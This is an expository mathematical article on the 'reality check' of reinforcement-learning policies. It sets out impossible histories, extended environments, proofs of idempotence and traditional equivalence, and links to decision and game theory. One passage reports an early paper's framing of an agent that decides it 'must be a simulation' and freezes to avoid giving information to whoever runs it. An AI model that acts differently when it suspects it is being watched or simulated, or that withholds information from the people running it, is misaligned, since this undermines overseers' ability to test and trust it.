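# Reflective consistency of an agent's policy: checking past actions against the policy that should have produced them

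## Policies, histories and actions the agent would never take

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program, called an agent, can learn to act by trial and error from a numerical reward. A policy describes the agent's behaviour with a rule that gives an action for every record of what the agent has received and done so far. Most of those records can never occur while the agent follows its policy, because they contain actions that the policy excludes. A policy can compare each past action in the record with the one it would have given, and respond differently if any don't match. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021; journal version November 2022) gave a recipe for turning any policy into one of this kind, and called the result the policy's "reality check". They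 call an agent "self-reflective" when it acts partly on considerations about its own hypothetical behaviour. The term "reflective consistency", which is not theirs, here describes a policy that already behaves as its own reality check would.

### The agent and its environment

At each step, the agent receives a percept, which is an observation together with a reward, and responds with an action. The percepts are written x₁, x₂ and so on, and the actions y₁, y₂ and so on. A history is the alternating record x₁y₁x₂y₂…xₙ, which ends in a percept because the agent acts next. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, has the agent move first, whereas Alexander and colleagues have the environment move first, but this choice does not affect anything below.

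A policy, written π, is a function that gives an action for every history. Leike allows a policy to give probabilities over actions; a policy is deterministic if it always puts all the probability on one action. Policies here are deterministic unless the text says otherwise. A fixed function can describe a learning agent because whatever the agent has learned, it has learned from its history, and the history is the input to π. For example, an agent that presses a lever more often after the lever has produced a reward is following one unchanging rule that gives different actions for different histories.

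An ordinary environment, written μ, is a function too. It supplies a first percept x₁, then takes the history up to and including the agent's latest action, x₁y₁…xₙyₙ, and returns the next percept xₙ₊₁, which depends only on that history. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call this picture dualistic, meaning that the agent and environment are separate and the environment's only information about the agent is the actions it takes. This is accurate for a chess program but less so for a program whose source code other programs can read.

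Suppose a machine has a lamp and accepts two actions, S (toggle the lamp) and W (wait). The lamp is initially off. Each percept reports whether the lamp is on or off and carries a reward of 1 if on and 0 if off. Under the policy π, the agent chooses S if the latest percept shows the lamp off and W if it shows the lamp on. The first three steps are as follows.

- The machine opens with x₁ = (off, 0), and π gives y₁ = S.
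- The machine returns x₂ = (on, 1), and π, applied to x₁y₁x₂, gives y₂ = W.
- The machine returns x₃ = (on, 1), and π, applied to x₁y₁x₂y₂x₃, gives y₃ = W.

After that, the lamp stays on and the agent waits forever. This policy depends only on the latest percept, but a policy can depend on anything in the record, including the agent's own earlier actions.

### Possible and impossible histories

Alexander and colleagues call a history x₁y₁…xₙ possible for π if π(x₁y₁…xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n − 1. Otherwise the history is impossible for π. In other words, a history is possible if the policy, given the record up to just before each action, always returns the action that was recorded. Leike uses a more common term for the same relation and says that the policy is "consistent with" the history.

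The test checks only the recorded actions and puts no condition on the percepts. This is easy to forget, because in everyday speech an impossible history is one the world could not produce. Here are four short histories for the lamp machine, with what π does next in each.

| History | Would the machine return these percepts? | Possible for π? | Next action under π |
|---|---|---|---|
| (off, 0) S (on, 1) | yes | yes | W |
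| (off, 0) S (off, 0) | no | yes | S |
| (off, 0) W (off, 0) | yes | no | S |
| (off, 0) W (on, 1) | no | no | W |

In the second row, the agent switched the lamp and the lamp stayed off. The machine as described never does that, but the agent did what π prescribes, so the history is possible for π. In the third row, the machine works as described, but the agent waited in the dark, which π never does. That history is impossible for π, though it is possible for a policy that prescribes waiting in the dark. Every history is possible for some policy, since we can always write a rule that prescribes exactly the actions in the record.

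The definition implies that a history consisting of a single percept is possible for every policy, because it contains no action to check. It also implies that if a history is impossible, so is every continuation of it. Even if all the later actions follow the policy, the continuation still includes the action that the policy would never take.

The last column of the table has an entry in all four rows because a policy is a function on all histories, but only some of those histories can occur under π. For a fixed sequence of n percepts and two possible actions, the record has n − 1 places for an action, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to fill them in. Only one of these is possible under π, because π determines each action from the percepts and actions before it. With two percepts, half of the action sequences are possible; with three, a quarter; and with eleven, one in 1,024. If there are three actions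 instead of two, the share for eleven percepts is one in 59,049.

The lamp machine has two lamp states and two rewards, which make four conceivable percepts, so there are 4³ × 2² = 256 histories with three percepts. Of these, 64 are possible for π, and only one occurs when π interacts with this machine. However we changed the policy's actions on the 192 impossible histories, the agent would still switch the lamp on and leave it on.

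A policy π is defined even on histories containing actions it would never take. This is partly for convenience, since a function on all histories is simpler to state than one whose domain depends on its own values. The extra entries are also useful in planning. Everitt and colleagues call a policy optimal and time consistent if, after every history, it picks the action of highest value, where the value of an action is the reward to expect if the agent takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. To calculate the value of an action that π rejects, one must know what π does once that action is in the record, even though such a history is impossible under π. So an agent can need to know what π does on an impossible history to see why it should reject the action that leads there.

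Everitt and colleagues encounter a related difficulty with agents that have beliefs about their own behaviour. If the agent's model of the world gave an action probability zero, the agent could not work out what would follow from it, because conditioning on a zero-probability event is undefined. They therefore require the model to give every action a positive probability. The policy itself stays deterministic, so the agent is formally uncertain about what its own fixed rule will make it do. They acknowledge that the model doesn't match the facts, and accept this because it lets the agent deliberate.

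### Two other kinds of consistency

The literature uses "reflective consistency" and related terms in two other senses. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent whenever an agent that uses it wishes she had a different one. His main case is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects her to also take a second box, which holds a thousand dollars. An agent who counts only the causal effects of her choice takes both, since the contents of the closed box are already fixed. But if she considers the problem in advance, she would rather rewrite herself as an agent who takes only the closed box. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) calls this kind of decision theory "unstable under reflection", and *Functional Decision Theory*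 (2017) treats stability as a standard, saying that one would expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. The other sense is older and concerns plans. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who is free to reconsider a consumption plan later will follow it. He concluded that the person generally will not, even if everything turns out as expected, unless he discounts the future at a constant rate. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, studied the same question for agents that choose actions based on their histories. Yudkowsky regards the first sense as a generalisation of the second, because an agent who foresees abandoning her plan wishes that her future algorithm would decide otherwise.

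An agent's past actions can all match its policy even if the agent abandons its plans or regrets having that policy. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of an agent that cares only about the present step and the next one. It can move up and collect a reward, or move right, where a somewhat larger reward will be available a step later. At the first step it moves right, intending to move up at the second for a reward of 2/3. At the second step the same reasoning applies, so it moves right again. This continues forever, and the agent never collects a reward. Yet its policy, as a function from histories to actions, gives "right" after each of these histories, so the recorded actions match the policy and the history is possible for the agent at every length. Similarly, an agent who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and regrets being the sort of agent who does can still confirm that she acted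 as her policy prescribes.

### Environments that react to what the agent would do

The predictor in Newcomb's problem does not fit the definition of an ordinary environment. It fills the box before the agent acts, based on what the agent would do, and the history up to that point does not contain this information. Alexander and colleagues allow for such cases with extended environments, which receive the policy as an input along with the history. An extended environment can run the agent on any history and use the results to compute the next percept.

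Their illustration is an obstacle course. In an ordinary course, spikes might appear when the player steps on a button, and a player who spends enough time there will work out the connection. In the extended version there is no button, and spikes appear if the player would step on a button if there were one. A player who studies only what has happened so far may well see spikes that come and go for no reason. An agent built for ordinary environments can still run in the extended course, since it still receives percepts and returns actions, but it may struggle to predict anything.

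Alexander and colleagues reject the idea that an ordinary environment could get the same effect by rewinding, which would mean sending the agent down one path, noting what it does, resetting the environment and sending it down another. The first path would still be in the agent's history, so the agent would remember it, and the memory might change what it does on the second. The extended environment avoids this by simulating the agent separately, so that nothing from the simulation enters the agent's own history.

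The missing button changes only what the agent sees. A history with a button added to the latest observation may contain only actions the agent would have taken, in which case it is possible for that agent. An extended environment can also use histories that are impossible for the agent. Alexander and colleagues imagine an environment that simulates what an agent would do immediately after jumping off a certain bridge, even when it is doubtful that the agent would ever jump. That history is impossible for any agent that would never jump. To do well across many such environments, they suggest, an agent may have to consider what it would do after having done "the one thing I would never ever do". For the lamp machine, such an environment would run π on the third row of the table and make the next reward depend on the output.

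Suppose an agent checks its record before every action, and whenever it finds an action it would not have taken, it drops its usual policy and repeats its first action. Someone watching the agent at the lamp machine will presumably see no change in its behaviour, as long as the record is accurate and the agent keeps to its rule, because every action in the record came from the agent itself. Someone who can give a copy of the agent an invented record has a better chance of detecting a difference.

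## The reality check: a policy that audits its own past

An agent that compares its record with its policy needs a rule for what to do next, both when every action matches and when one does not. Alexander and colleagues supply such a rule by turning any policy π into a second policy, π_RC, which is the reality check of π. After a history x₁y₁…xₙ,

- π_RC(x₁y₁…xₙ) = π(x₁y₁…xₙ) if the history is possible for π_RC;
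- π_RC(x₁y₁…xₙ) = π(x₁) otherwise.

In the second line, π(x₁) is the action that π gives when the history contains only the first percept. The paper calls an agent in this situation frozen. Since every continuation of an impossible history is also impossible, the agent repeats π(x₁) at every later step. This action need not be the y₁ in the record. It depends on x₁, so the agent may freeze on different actions after records with different first percepts.

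### Why the definition is not circular

The definition of π_RC refers to π_RC itself, but it isn't circular, because the condition in the first line concerns only earlier points in the record. To find out whether x₁y₁…xₙ is possible for π_RC, we have to know what π_RC gives after x₁, after x₁y₁x₂, and so on up to x₁y₁…xₙ₋₁, and all of these histories have fewer than n percepts. A history of one percept contains no action to check, so π_RC(x₁) = π(x₁) for any first percept. These values determine which two-percept histories are possible for π_RC, and therefore what π_RC gives after each of them. Those values in turn determine which three-percept histories are possible, and so on for any length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* describes recursion as making a function's value for one argument depend on its values for arguments that are in some sense "smaller",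 which here means shorter.

A rule that refers to itself can fail to define a policy. Suppose there are two actions. If we require a policy to give, after each history, the action it does not give after that history, no policy qualifies. If we require it to give the action it does give, every policy qualifies, so we haven't defined a particular one. Both rules specify the policy's action after a history in terms of that same action. The definition of π_RC avoids this problem because it refers only to the policy's actions after shorter histories.

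### Two histories worked by hand

In the lamp machine, the policy π toggles the lamp (S) if it is off and waits (W) if it is on. The first example is the history (off, 0) S (on, 1) W (on, 1).

- After (off, 0) there is nothing to check, so π_RC gives the same action as π, which is S. The record also has S.
- After (off, 0) S (on, 1) the only recorded action has already passed, so π_RC again gives the same action as π, which is W. The record also has W.
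- Both recorded actions match, so the whole history is possible for π_RC. The next action is the one π gives, W.

In the history (off, 0) S (on, 1) S (off, 0) S (on, 1), the agent switched the lamp on, then off, then on again. The machine would return these percepts in response to those actions. The first action passes the check as before, but the second fails because π_RC gives W after (off, 0) S (on, 1) and the history has S. π_RC therefore could not have produced this history, and we need not check the third action. The next action is π(x₁), which is S because the lamp was off at the start. Under π, the next action would have been W because the lamp is now on.

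An agent that freezes on S keeps choosing to toggle the lamp, so the lamp keeps switching on and off for as long as the agent runs. If the lamp had been on at the start, the agent would have frozen on W and left it on.

The reality check changes the action on only some impossible histories. After (off, 0) W (off, 0), for example, π gives S because the lamp is off now, and π_RC gives S because the lamp was off at the start. Four conceivable percepts and two actions make 32 histories of two percepts. Of these, 16 are impossible for π, and the check changes the action on eight of those 16.

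### Checking against the original policy

The definition compares the record with π_RC, whose values we have to work out as we go. Comparing it with π would be simpler, because we already have π. The two comparisons can disagree about a particular action. In the history (off, 0) W (on, 1) W (on, 1), the second action matches π, which waits when the lamp is on, but not π_RC, which has already frozen on S. Both comparisons still reject this history, because the first action matches neither policy.

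Alexander and colleagues prove that the verdicts always coincide in this way. Let ρ be the policy that gives π(x₁y₁…xₙ) if the history is possible for π, and π(x₁) otherwise. Let hᵢ be the part of the history that ends in the i-th percept, so that h₁ is the first percept alone and hₙ is the whole history. They prove by induction on n that ρ and π_RC are the same policy. For n = 1, both policies give π(h₁). For n > 1, assume that ρ and π_RC agree on every history with fewer than n percepts.

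*Case 1: hₙ is possible for π.* Then π(hᵢ) = yᵢ for every i < n. Each of these shorter histories is also possible for π, so ρ(hᵢ) = π(hᵢ) = yᵢ by the definition of ρ. By the assumption, π_RC(hᵢ) = yᵢ. So hₙ is possible for π_RC, and π_RC(hₙ) = π(hₙ) = ρ(hₙ).

*Case 2: hₙ is impossible for π.* Let i be the first index where π(hᵢ) ≠ yᵢ. All the actions before yᵢ match π, so by the reasoning of the first case they also match π_RC. Then hᵢ is possible for π_RC, so π_RC(hᵢ) = π(hᵢ) ≠ yᵢ. Therefore hₙ is impossible for π_RC, and both ρ and π_RC give π(x₁).

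The second case explains why the disagreement in the lamp example did no harm. π and π_RC give the same actions until the first mismatch, so that mismatch occurs at the same point under both. They may differ afterwards, but one failed check is enough to determine the result.

### What this saves

The result makes the check much cheaper to compute. (The arithmetic here does not come from the paper.) Suppose a program follows the original definition literally and stores nothing along the way. Let T(n) be the number of times it must run π to find π_RC after a possible history of n percepts. The program works out π_RC on each of the n − 1 shorter histories, starting afresh each time, and then runs π once on the full history. So T(1) = 1, and for larger n

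T(n) = T(1) + T(2) + … + T(n − 1) + 1.

This gives T(2) = 2, T(3) = 4 and T(4) = 8. Each further percept doubles the count, so T(n) = 2ⁿ⁻¹. A program that compares the record with π directly runs π once on each of the n − 1 shorter histories and once on the full one, for n runs in total. With 20 percepts, the literal program runs π 524,288 times and the direct one 20 times. With 30 percepts, the figures are 536,870,912 and 30. Impossible histories never require more runs than possible ones of the same length, because either program can stop at the first mismatch.

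A programmer could avoid the doubling without the theorem by storing π_RC(h₁), using it to find π_RC(h₂), and so on. This too takes only n runs of π. With the theorem, we can also check any record without knowing any value of π_RC.

The software that Alexander and colleagues released checks new actions without going back over the record. Practical reinforcement-learning programs usually store what they have learned and update it after each action, a process known as training, rather than processing the whole history at every step. The reality-check version of a program contains a copy of the original. At each training step, it compares the action in the new data with the one it would have taken itself. If the two match, it passes the data to the inner copy to learn from. Otherwise it ignores all further data and repeats its first action. It doesn't need to recheck older actions, because a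 mismatch among those would already have stopped it from learning.

### Checking twice

Since π_RC is itself a policy, we can take its reality check. The resulting agent checks whether π_RC, which already performs such checks, would have taken each recorded action. Alexander and colleagues prove that the reality check of π_RC is π_RC, so repeating the operation changes nothing and there is no regress of further checks. Mathematicians call an operation with this property idempotent.

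Let π′ be the reality check of π_RC. By definition, π′(hₙ) = π_RC(hₙ) if hₙ is possible for π′, and π′(hₙ) = π_RC(x₁) otherwise. We again use induction on n. With one percept, both policies give π(x₁). For n > 1, assume π′ and π_RC agree on every shorter history.

*Case 1: hₙ is possible for π_RC.* Then π_RC(hᵢ) = yᵢ for every i < n, and by the assumption π′(hᵢ) = yᵢ too. So hₙ is possible for π′, and π′(hₙ) = π_RC(hₙ).

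*Case 2: hₙ is impossible for π_RC.* Then π_RC(hᵢ) ≠ yᵢ for some i < n, and by the assumption π′(hᵢ) ≠ yᵢ. So hₙ is also impossible for π′, and π′ gives π_RC(x₁) = π(x₁). The policy π_RC also gives π(x₁), because hₙ is impossible for it.

### Which policies are reflectively consistent

A reflectively consistent policy π equals its own reality check, so π(h) = π_RC(h) for every history h. By the theorem about checking against π, π_RC(h) is π(h) if h is possible for π, and π(x₁) if it is not. The two policies therefore always agree on possible histories, and π is reflectively consistent exactly when it repeats its first action, π(x₁), on every impossible history. The policy π_RC does this by definition, which gives a second, shorter proof that checking twice adds nothing.

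The lamp policy is not reflectively consistent, because after (off, 0) W (on, 1) it gives W although its first action was S. A policy that gives S after every history is reflectively consistent, but most policies are not. Counting only histories of one or two percepts in the lamp machine, a policy has 36 entries. Once we have chosen the rest, reflective consistency determines the 16 entries for impossible histories, so only one policy in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, is reflectively consistent.

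The policy that always gives S needs no memory, let alone a review of its past. The definition of π_RC specifies a function, and different programs can compute the same function, some without reviewing past actions. Alexander and colleagues may well be right that looking back over the record and verifying one's own actions is inherently self-reflective, but a policy's reflective consistency doesn't show that the agent reflects on anything.

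Reflective consistency constrains how a policy responds to records the agent could not have produced. It is much stronger than agreement with the histories a policy produces itself, which every deterministic policy has. If π chose every action in a record, then yᵢ = π(hᵢ) for each i, and the record is possible for π. This is true of the lamp policy and any other deterministic policy, however erratic, so the check makes no difference in an ordinary environment.

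### A fixed default action

Alexander and colleagues also consider a simpler version, in which the agent follows π on possible histories and takes an action y, chosen in advance, on all others. They call this the reality check of π defaulting to y. With W as the default, a frozen agent at the lamp machine always waits, whether the lamp started on or off.

They note that their theorem and its proof would need only easy changes to cover this version, and the arguments above show why. The induction that lets us check against π requires the frozen action only to be the same for ρ and π_RC. The induction for checking twice also needs π_RC(x₁) = π(x₁), so that the second check falls back on the same action as the first. With a fixed default, both requirements hold trivially.

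The authors prefer to repeat the first action, partly because that avoids an arbitrary choice of y and partly because the first action is always available. Their formal definitions assume one fixed set of actions, but test environments such as those in OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection, each have their own. A program meant to run in all of them cannot have a particular action built in, since some environments may not offer it, but it can repeat the action π has just given in that environment.

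The choice of default is a convention about how to freeze, and it affects which policies count as reflectively consistent. A policy that always gives S equals its reality check under the paper's definition and under the version that defaults to S. It does not equal the version that defaults to W, because that version waits after every impossible history. There may be good reasons to prefer one convention, but the two theorems don't provide any, since they hold under every such convention.

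### A dreamer and a simulated agent

Alexander and colleagues loosely compare an agent that freezes, instead of carrying on as π would, to someone who suspects that she is dreaming and asks, "How did I get here?" If π responds to the first percept with some action other than y₁, then any record that opens with x₁y₁ contains a step that the agent would not have taken. It is as if the agent concludes that "this is clearly not reality" and stops responding to what it sees.

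In the October 2021 version of the paper, Alexander and colleagues also gave the agent a motive for freezing. The agent concludes that it "must be a simulation" and freezes to avoid giving information to whoever is running it. The corresponding passage in the 2022 text keeps the thought that the history is unreal but leaves out the motive.

In the dreamer's test, a mismatch shows that the agent is not living through the history in front of it, provided that the policy is deterministic and the record is accurate whenever it is real. The absence of a mismatch doesn't show that the history is real, because the check ignores percepts. For example, if someone ran the lamp agent on (off, 0) S (off, 0), a history whose percepts the machine would never return, the agent would carry on.

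If you run the frozen agent π_RC on an impossible history, it returns π(x₁), the same reply it gives to x₁ alone. So nobody can learn from π_RC what π would have done after an impossible history. The version with a fixed default reveals slightly less, because y does not depend on π. If secrecy were the purpose, that would be a reason to choose the fixed default, though the paper does not discuss it.

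## Why the check changes nothing in an ordinary environment

A policy and its reality check can differ on many histories. For the lamp policy π, they differ on 96 of the 256 histories with three percepts. All 96 are impossible for π, and in each the first and third percepts show the lamp in different states. An agent that follows its policy never encounters these histories, so the differences should never affect its behavior. To prove this, we need to define precisely what it means for two policies to agree wherever it matters, and show that both the actions and the percepts stay the same.

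### Traditional equivalence

Alexander and colleagues call two policies σ and τ traditionally equivalent if σ(h) = τ(h) for every history h that is possible for σ. The policies may differ in any way after a history that is impossible for σ. The name comes from "traditional" environments, their term for ordinary ones.

For example, the policy that follows π on possible histories and waits after every impossible one is traditionally equivalent to π. The policy that always toggles the lamp is not equivalent to π, because π waits after the history (off, 0) S (on, 1), which is possible for π.

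Two policies can behave identically at the lamp machine without being traditionally equivalent. Suppose a policy copies π except after the history (off, 0) S (off, 0), where π toggles again and the other policy waits. The lamp machine never produces this history, so the two policies always act the same there. But the history is possible for π, and the policies would act differently on a machine whose faulty switch produced it.

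### Why a one-sided definition is enough

The definition refers only to histories that are possible for σ, not to those possible for τ. Relations defined asymmetrically often hold in only one direction. For example, we could say that τ "covers" σ if τ gives S wherever σ does. Every policy then covers the one that always waits, but that policy covers hardly any others. It might seem that traditional equivalence could also hold in only one direction, since τ could have a possible history that σ doesn't have, and the two could disagree there.

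Alexander and colleagues rule this out by considering a shortest disagreement. Assume σ and τ agree on every history possible for σ. Suppose, for contradiction, that they disagree on some history possible for τ, and let h = x₁y₁…xₙ be such a history with the fewest percepts. As before, hᵢ is the part of h that ends in the i-th percept.

- Since h is possible for τ, τ(hᵢ) = yᵢ for every i < n. Each hᵢ is also possible for τ, because it is the beginning of a history that is.
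- σ and τ agree on each of these hᵢ. If they disagreed on one, it would be a shorter disagreement than h, and we chose h to be as short as possible. So σ(hᵢ) = yᵢ for every i < n.
- This means that h is possible for σ.
- By assumption, σ and τ agree on every history possible for σ, so σ(h) = τ(h). But we chose h because they disagree on it.

So there is no such history, and traditional equivalence is symmetric. The argument works because two policies must disagree on a history that is possible for both before their possible histories can differ. For example, the history (off, 0) S (on, 1) S (on, 1) is possible for the policy that always toggles but impossible for π, and the two policies disagree about what to do next. But they had already disagreed one step earlier, after (off, 0) S (on, 1), which is possible for both, so they are not equivalent even under the one-sided definition.

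An equivalence relation also has to be reflexive and transitive. Traditional equivalence is reflexive because every policy agrees with itself. For transitivity, suppose σ is traditionally equivalent to τ, and τ to a third policy υ. Let h be possible for σ. The earlier parts of h are also possible for σ, so τ gives the recorded action after each of them, and h is possible for τ. Therefore σ(h) = τ(h) = υ(h).

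These arguments also show that traditionally equivalent policies have the same possible histories. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) make this part of the definition in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*. Their agents may choose at random, and two equivalent agents must have the same possible histories and behave identically on them. If two deterministic policies agree on every history possible for one of them, they meet both requirements.

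### A policy is traditionally equivalent to its reality check

We have to show that π_RC(h) = π(h) whenever h is possible for π. By the earlier theorem, we can check the record against π instead of π_RC. It is enough to show that h passes this check, because π_RC then gives the same action as π.

Alexander and colleagues argue from the original definition instead, by induction on the number of percepts. When n = 1, there are no earlier actions to check, so the first line of the definition applies. For n > 1, let h = x₁y₁…xₙ be possible for π, and assume the result for shorter histories. Each prefix hᵢ = x₁y₁…xᵢ with i < n is possible for π, so π_RC(hᵢ) = π(hᵢ) by the assumption, and π(hᵢ) = yᵢ because h is possible for π. So π_RC would have taken every recorded action, which means h is possible for π_RC, and the first line of the definition gives π_RC(h) = π(h).

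By symmetry, π and π_RC also agree on every history that π_RC could have produced. So all 96 of their disagreements at the lamp machine are on histories that neither policy could have produced.

### The check never fails on a genuine record

Suppose π_RC interacts with an environment, possibly an extended one, and h = x₁y₁…xₙ is the record just after some percept. Alexander and colleagues next show that π_RC(h) = π(h), which they call "equivalence on genuine history".

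Alexander and colleagues derive this result from traditional equivalence in the 2022 paper. They prove it by a separate induction in the October 2021 version, which does not yet include that notion. The result also follows from the definition of π_RC alone. Any history that a deterministic policy produces is possible for that policy, so a history h produced by π_RC is possible for π_RC, and on such histories π_RC gives the same action as π.

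So π_RC never freezes on a history it has actually produced. Alexander and colleagues add the proviso "if π does not" because π may itself settle on one action forever. For example, the lamp policy waits forever once the lamp is on, so its actions at the machine are S, W, W, W and so on. Its reality check also waits forever, but only because π does. A frozen π_RC would repeat its first action, S.

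### The two interactions are the same

The last result concerns an ordinary environment μ. Running μ with π produces the infinite sequence x₁y₁x₂y₂…, and running it with π_RC produces x₁′y₁′x₂′y₂′…. Alexander and colleagues prove by induction that the two sequences are identical.

*Base case.* The first percepts and the first actions are the same.

1. x₁ = x₁′. Both are the percept that μ supplies before the agent has acted. This uses the assumption that percepts depend only on the history, which is empty at this point.
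2. y₁ = π(x₁) = π(x₁′). By line 1, π has the same input both times. This uses determinism, since a deterministic policy gives the same action for the same input.
3. π(x₁′) = π_RC(x₁′) = y₁′. This uses only the definition of π_RC, which gives the same action as π after a single percept.

*Induction step.* Assume that the two runs agree up to and including the n-th action.

4. xₙ₊₁ = μ(x₁y₁…xₙyₙ) = μ(x₁′y₁′…xₙ′yₙ′) = xₙ₊₁′. By the induction assumption, μ has the same history as input in both runs. Since the next percept depends only on that history, it is the same in both.
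5. yₙ₊₁ = π(x₁y₁…xₙ₊₁) = π(x₁′y₁′…xₙ₊₁′). The two histories are equal by the induction assumption and line 4, and determinism does the rest, as in line 2.
6. π(x₁′y₁′…xₙ₊₁′) = π_RC(x₁′y₁′…xₙ₊₁′) = yₙ₊₁′. This is equivalence on genuine history. It uses the assumption that the record is accurate, meaning that each yᵢ′ in it really is the action π_RC chose at that point.

The runs therefore agree through action n + 1. Since this holds for every n, they agree forever. Rewards are part of the percepts, so the two agents also receive the same rewards in the same order.

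These six lines don't use the action that π_RC repeats when frozen, so the proof would still hold with any other response to impossible histories. The same argument works for any policy traditionally equivalent to π, with equivalence justifying lines 3 and 6. This is presumably why Alexander and colleagues say that Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence "clearly" gives traditionally equivalent agents the same score. The measure is a weighted average of an agent's total reward across ordinary environments, and each term of the average is the same for equivalent agents.

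The converse also holds, though the paper does not state it. If σ and τ are not traditionally equivalent, they behave differently in some ordinary environment. Let h = x₁y₁…xₙ be a shortest history that is possible for σ and on which they disagree. By the same reasoning as before, h is also possible for τ. Consider an environment that supplies x₁, …, xₙ in order, whatever the agent does. Both policies take the actions in h and then choose different actions. If the environment then gives a reward of 1 for the action σ(h), 0 for any other action, and nothing afterwards, σ's total reward is exactly 1 higher than τ's. So two policies are traditionally equivalent exactly when they behave identically in every ordinary environment.

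### What the induction assumes

Only the assumption about percepts appears in the statement of the result, as the restriction to ordinary environments. The other two assumptions are easy to overlook because they are built into the definitions of a policy and of an interaction.

Lines 2 and 5 require a deterministic policy, and so does the check itself. π_RC has to reproduce a choice from earlier in the run to determine whether it would have taken yᵢ, and a randomized policy might well choose differently the second time. The check applies π to hᵢ, so it compares yᵢ with what the agent would have done knowing only what it knew at that point. It doesn't use what the agent has learned since, which would make many of its early actions look like mistakes.

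The assumption about percepts has two parts. Nothing about the agent except its past actions may affect the next percept, and the same history must always lead to the same percept. A slot machine that pays out at random violates the second part. It could give π and π_RC different percepts in two separate runs, but it could also give different percepts in two runs of π.

An accurate record lists, in order, every percept the agent received and every action it chose. In the formal definition of an interaction, the action π_RC chooses, the action μ responds to and the action in the record are all the same yₙ. In a physical machine, these three can differ. If a motor slips or someone edits the memory, π_RC may find a past action in the record that it would never have chosen, and freeze permanently.

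The induction requires no other assumptions. The policy can be bad, the environment can have hidden internal states as long as the history determines them, and the agent doesn't need to know whether its environment is ordinary.

### One history or two interactions

π_RC and π are equivalent on genuine history in every extended environment, but their interactions with the environment can still differ. It can look puzzling that the two agents end up with different histories if π_RC always does what π would do.

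The first result involves only one run, in which π_RC interacts with μ. We take the resulting history and ask what π would give after it, without running π in the environment. The percepts in the history may have come from anywhere, including a simulation of the agent, because the check tests only the actions.

The second result compares two runs, so it also needs the percepts to match. An ordinary environment computes its next percept from the history alone, as μ(x₁y₁…xₙyₙ). An extended environment also takes the policy as input, so it computes μ(π, x₁y₁…xₙyₙ) in one run and μ(π_RC, x₁′y₁′…xₙ′yₙ′) in the other. These may differ even when the histories are equal. Both runs start with the empty history ⟨⟩, so line 1 of the proof would need μ(π, ⟨⟩) = μ(π_RC, ⟨⟩). This isn't guaranteed, because an environment can run the policy it is given on an impossible history, where π and π_RC may output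 different actions, and choose its first percept based on the result.

Suppose an extended lamp machine starts with the lamp on for π and off for π_RC. Then π waits and π_RC toggles, so the two runs differ from the first step. But π_RC still does what π would do in its place, since π also toggles when the lamp is off. The agents behave differently because they have received different percepts.

Because π_RC is equivalent to π on genuine history, every action in the run of π_RC satisfies yₙ′ = π(x₁′y₁′…xₙ′). In an ordinary environment, every percept satisfies xₙ₊₁′ = μ(x₁′y₁′…xₙ′yₙ′). Together with the first percept, these equations define the run of π, and they have only one solution, so the two runs coincide. In an extended environment, the actions still satisfy the same equations, but the equations for the percepts contain π_RC in place of π.

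### One reflectively consistent policy in each class

Two policies are traditionally equivalent, and so belong to the same equivalence class, exactly when their reality checks are identical. This corollary follows from the results so far but does not appear in Alexander and colleagues' paper.

Suppose first that σ and τ are traditionally equivalent, and let h be any history, with first percept x₁. Since σ and τ have the same possible histories, h is possible for both or for neither. If it is possible for both, then σ_RC(h) = σ(h) = τ(h) = τ_RC(h). If it is possible for neither, then σ_RC(h) = σ(x₁) and τ_RC(h) = τ(x₁). These actions are equal too, because a history of one percept is possible for every policy, and σ and τ agree on possible histories. So σ_RC and τ_RC are the same policy.

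Now suppose that σ_RC and τ_RC are the same policy. We know that σ is traditionally equivalent to σ_RC, and τ to τ_RC, so by symmetry and transitivity σ and τ are traditionally equivalent to each other.

Each class therefore contains exactly one reflectively consistent policy. The class of π contains π_RC, which is reflectively consistent because checking it a second time changes nothing. If σ and τ are both reflectively consistent and belong to the same class, then σ = σ_RC = τ_RC = τ, so the class contains no other such policy.

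This explains why only one policy in 65,536 is reflectively consistent at the lamp machine, counting only histories of one or two percepts. Policies are in the same class if they have the same 20 entries for possible histories, so there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) classes. The 65,536 policies in each class differ only in their entries for impossible histories. One of them is reflectively consistent, and in an ordinary environment nobody can distinguish it from the other 65,535 by its first two actions.

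If frozen agents took a fixed default action instead, the classes would be the same. Each class would still contain exactly one policy equal to its own reality check, though it would often be a different policy.

*Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (Wilson, 2025) reaches a comparable result for agents that keep a memory instead of a full history. Such an agent has one rule that chooses an action based on the current memory and another that updates the memory based on the old memory, the action and the new observation. Wilson calls two agents with the same set of memory states behaviourally equivalent if a single step has the same outcome for both in every memory state and every deterministic environment. Equivalent agents choose the same action in every memory state and can differ only in how they would update their memory after an action they do not choose in that state.

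Wilson matches each class of equivalent agents with exactly one "process function", a mathematical object from the foundations of physics. Converting an agent into its process function and back produces a particular member of its class, much as the reality check does. However, after a foreign action, this member's update rule ignores the recorded action and changes the memory as if the agent had followed its policy, so the agent carries on where π_RC would freeze.

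Wilson's relation is also stricter than traditional equivalence in one respect, because it compares agents in every memory state, including those they would never reach. If the memory is the full history, two behaviourally equivalent agents must also agree on impossible histories, so the lamp policy and its reality check are not equivalent under this relation.

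## The same equivalence in game theory and in the theory of universal agents

Game theorists compared strategies that differ only at unreachable points long before anyone defined the reality check. In a game where players take turns, a player's strategy gives a move for every point at which she might have to choose, including points she could reach only by departing from the strategy. A plan of action gives no moves for those points.

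### A game with one excluded point

Suppose Ann and Bob take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again. The game ends when someone stops, or after Ann's second move. The payoffs are as follows.

| Course of play | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops | 2 | 0 |
| Ann continues, Bob stops | 1 | 3 |
| Ann continues, Bob continues, Ann stops | 4 | 2 |
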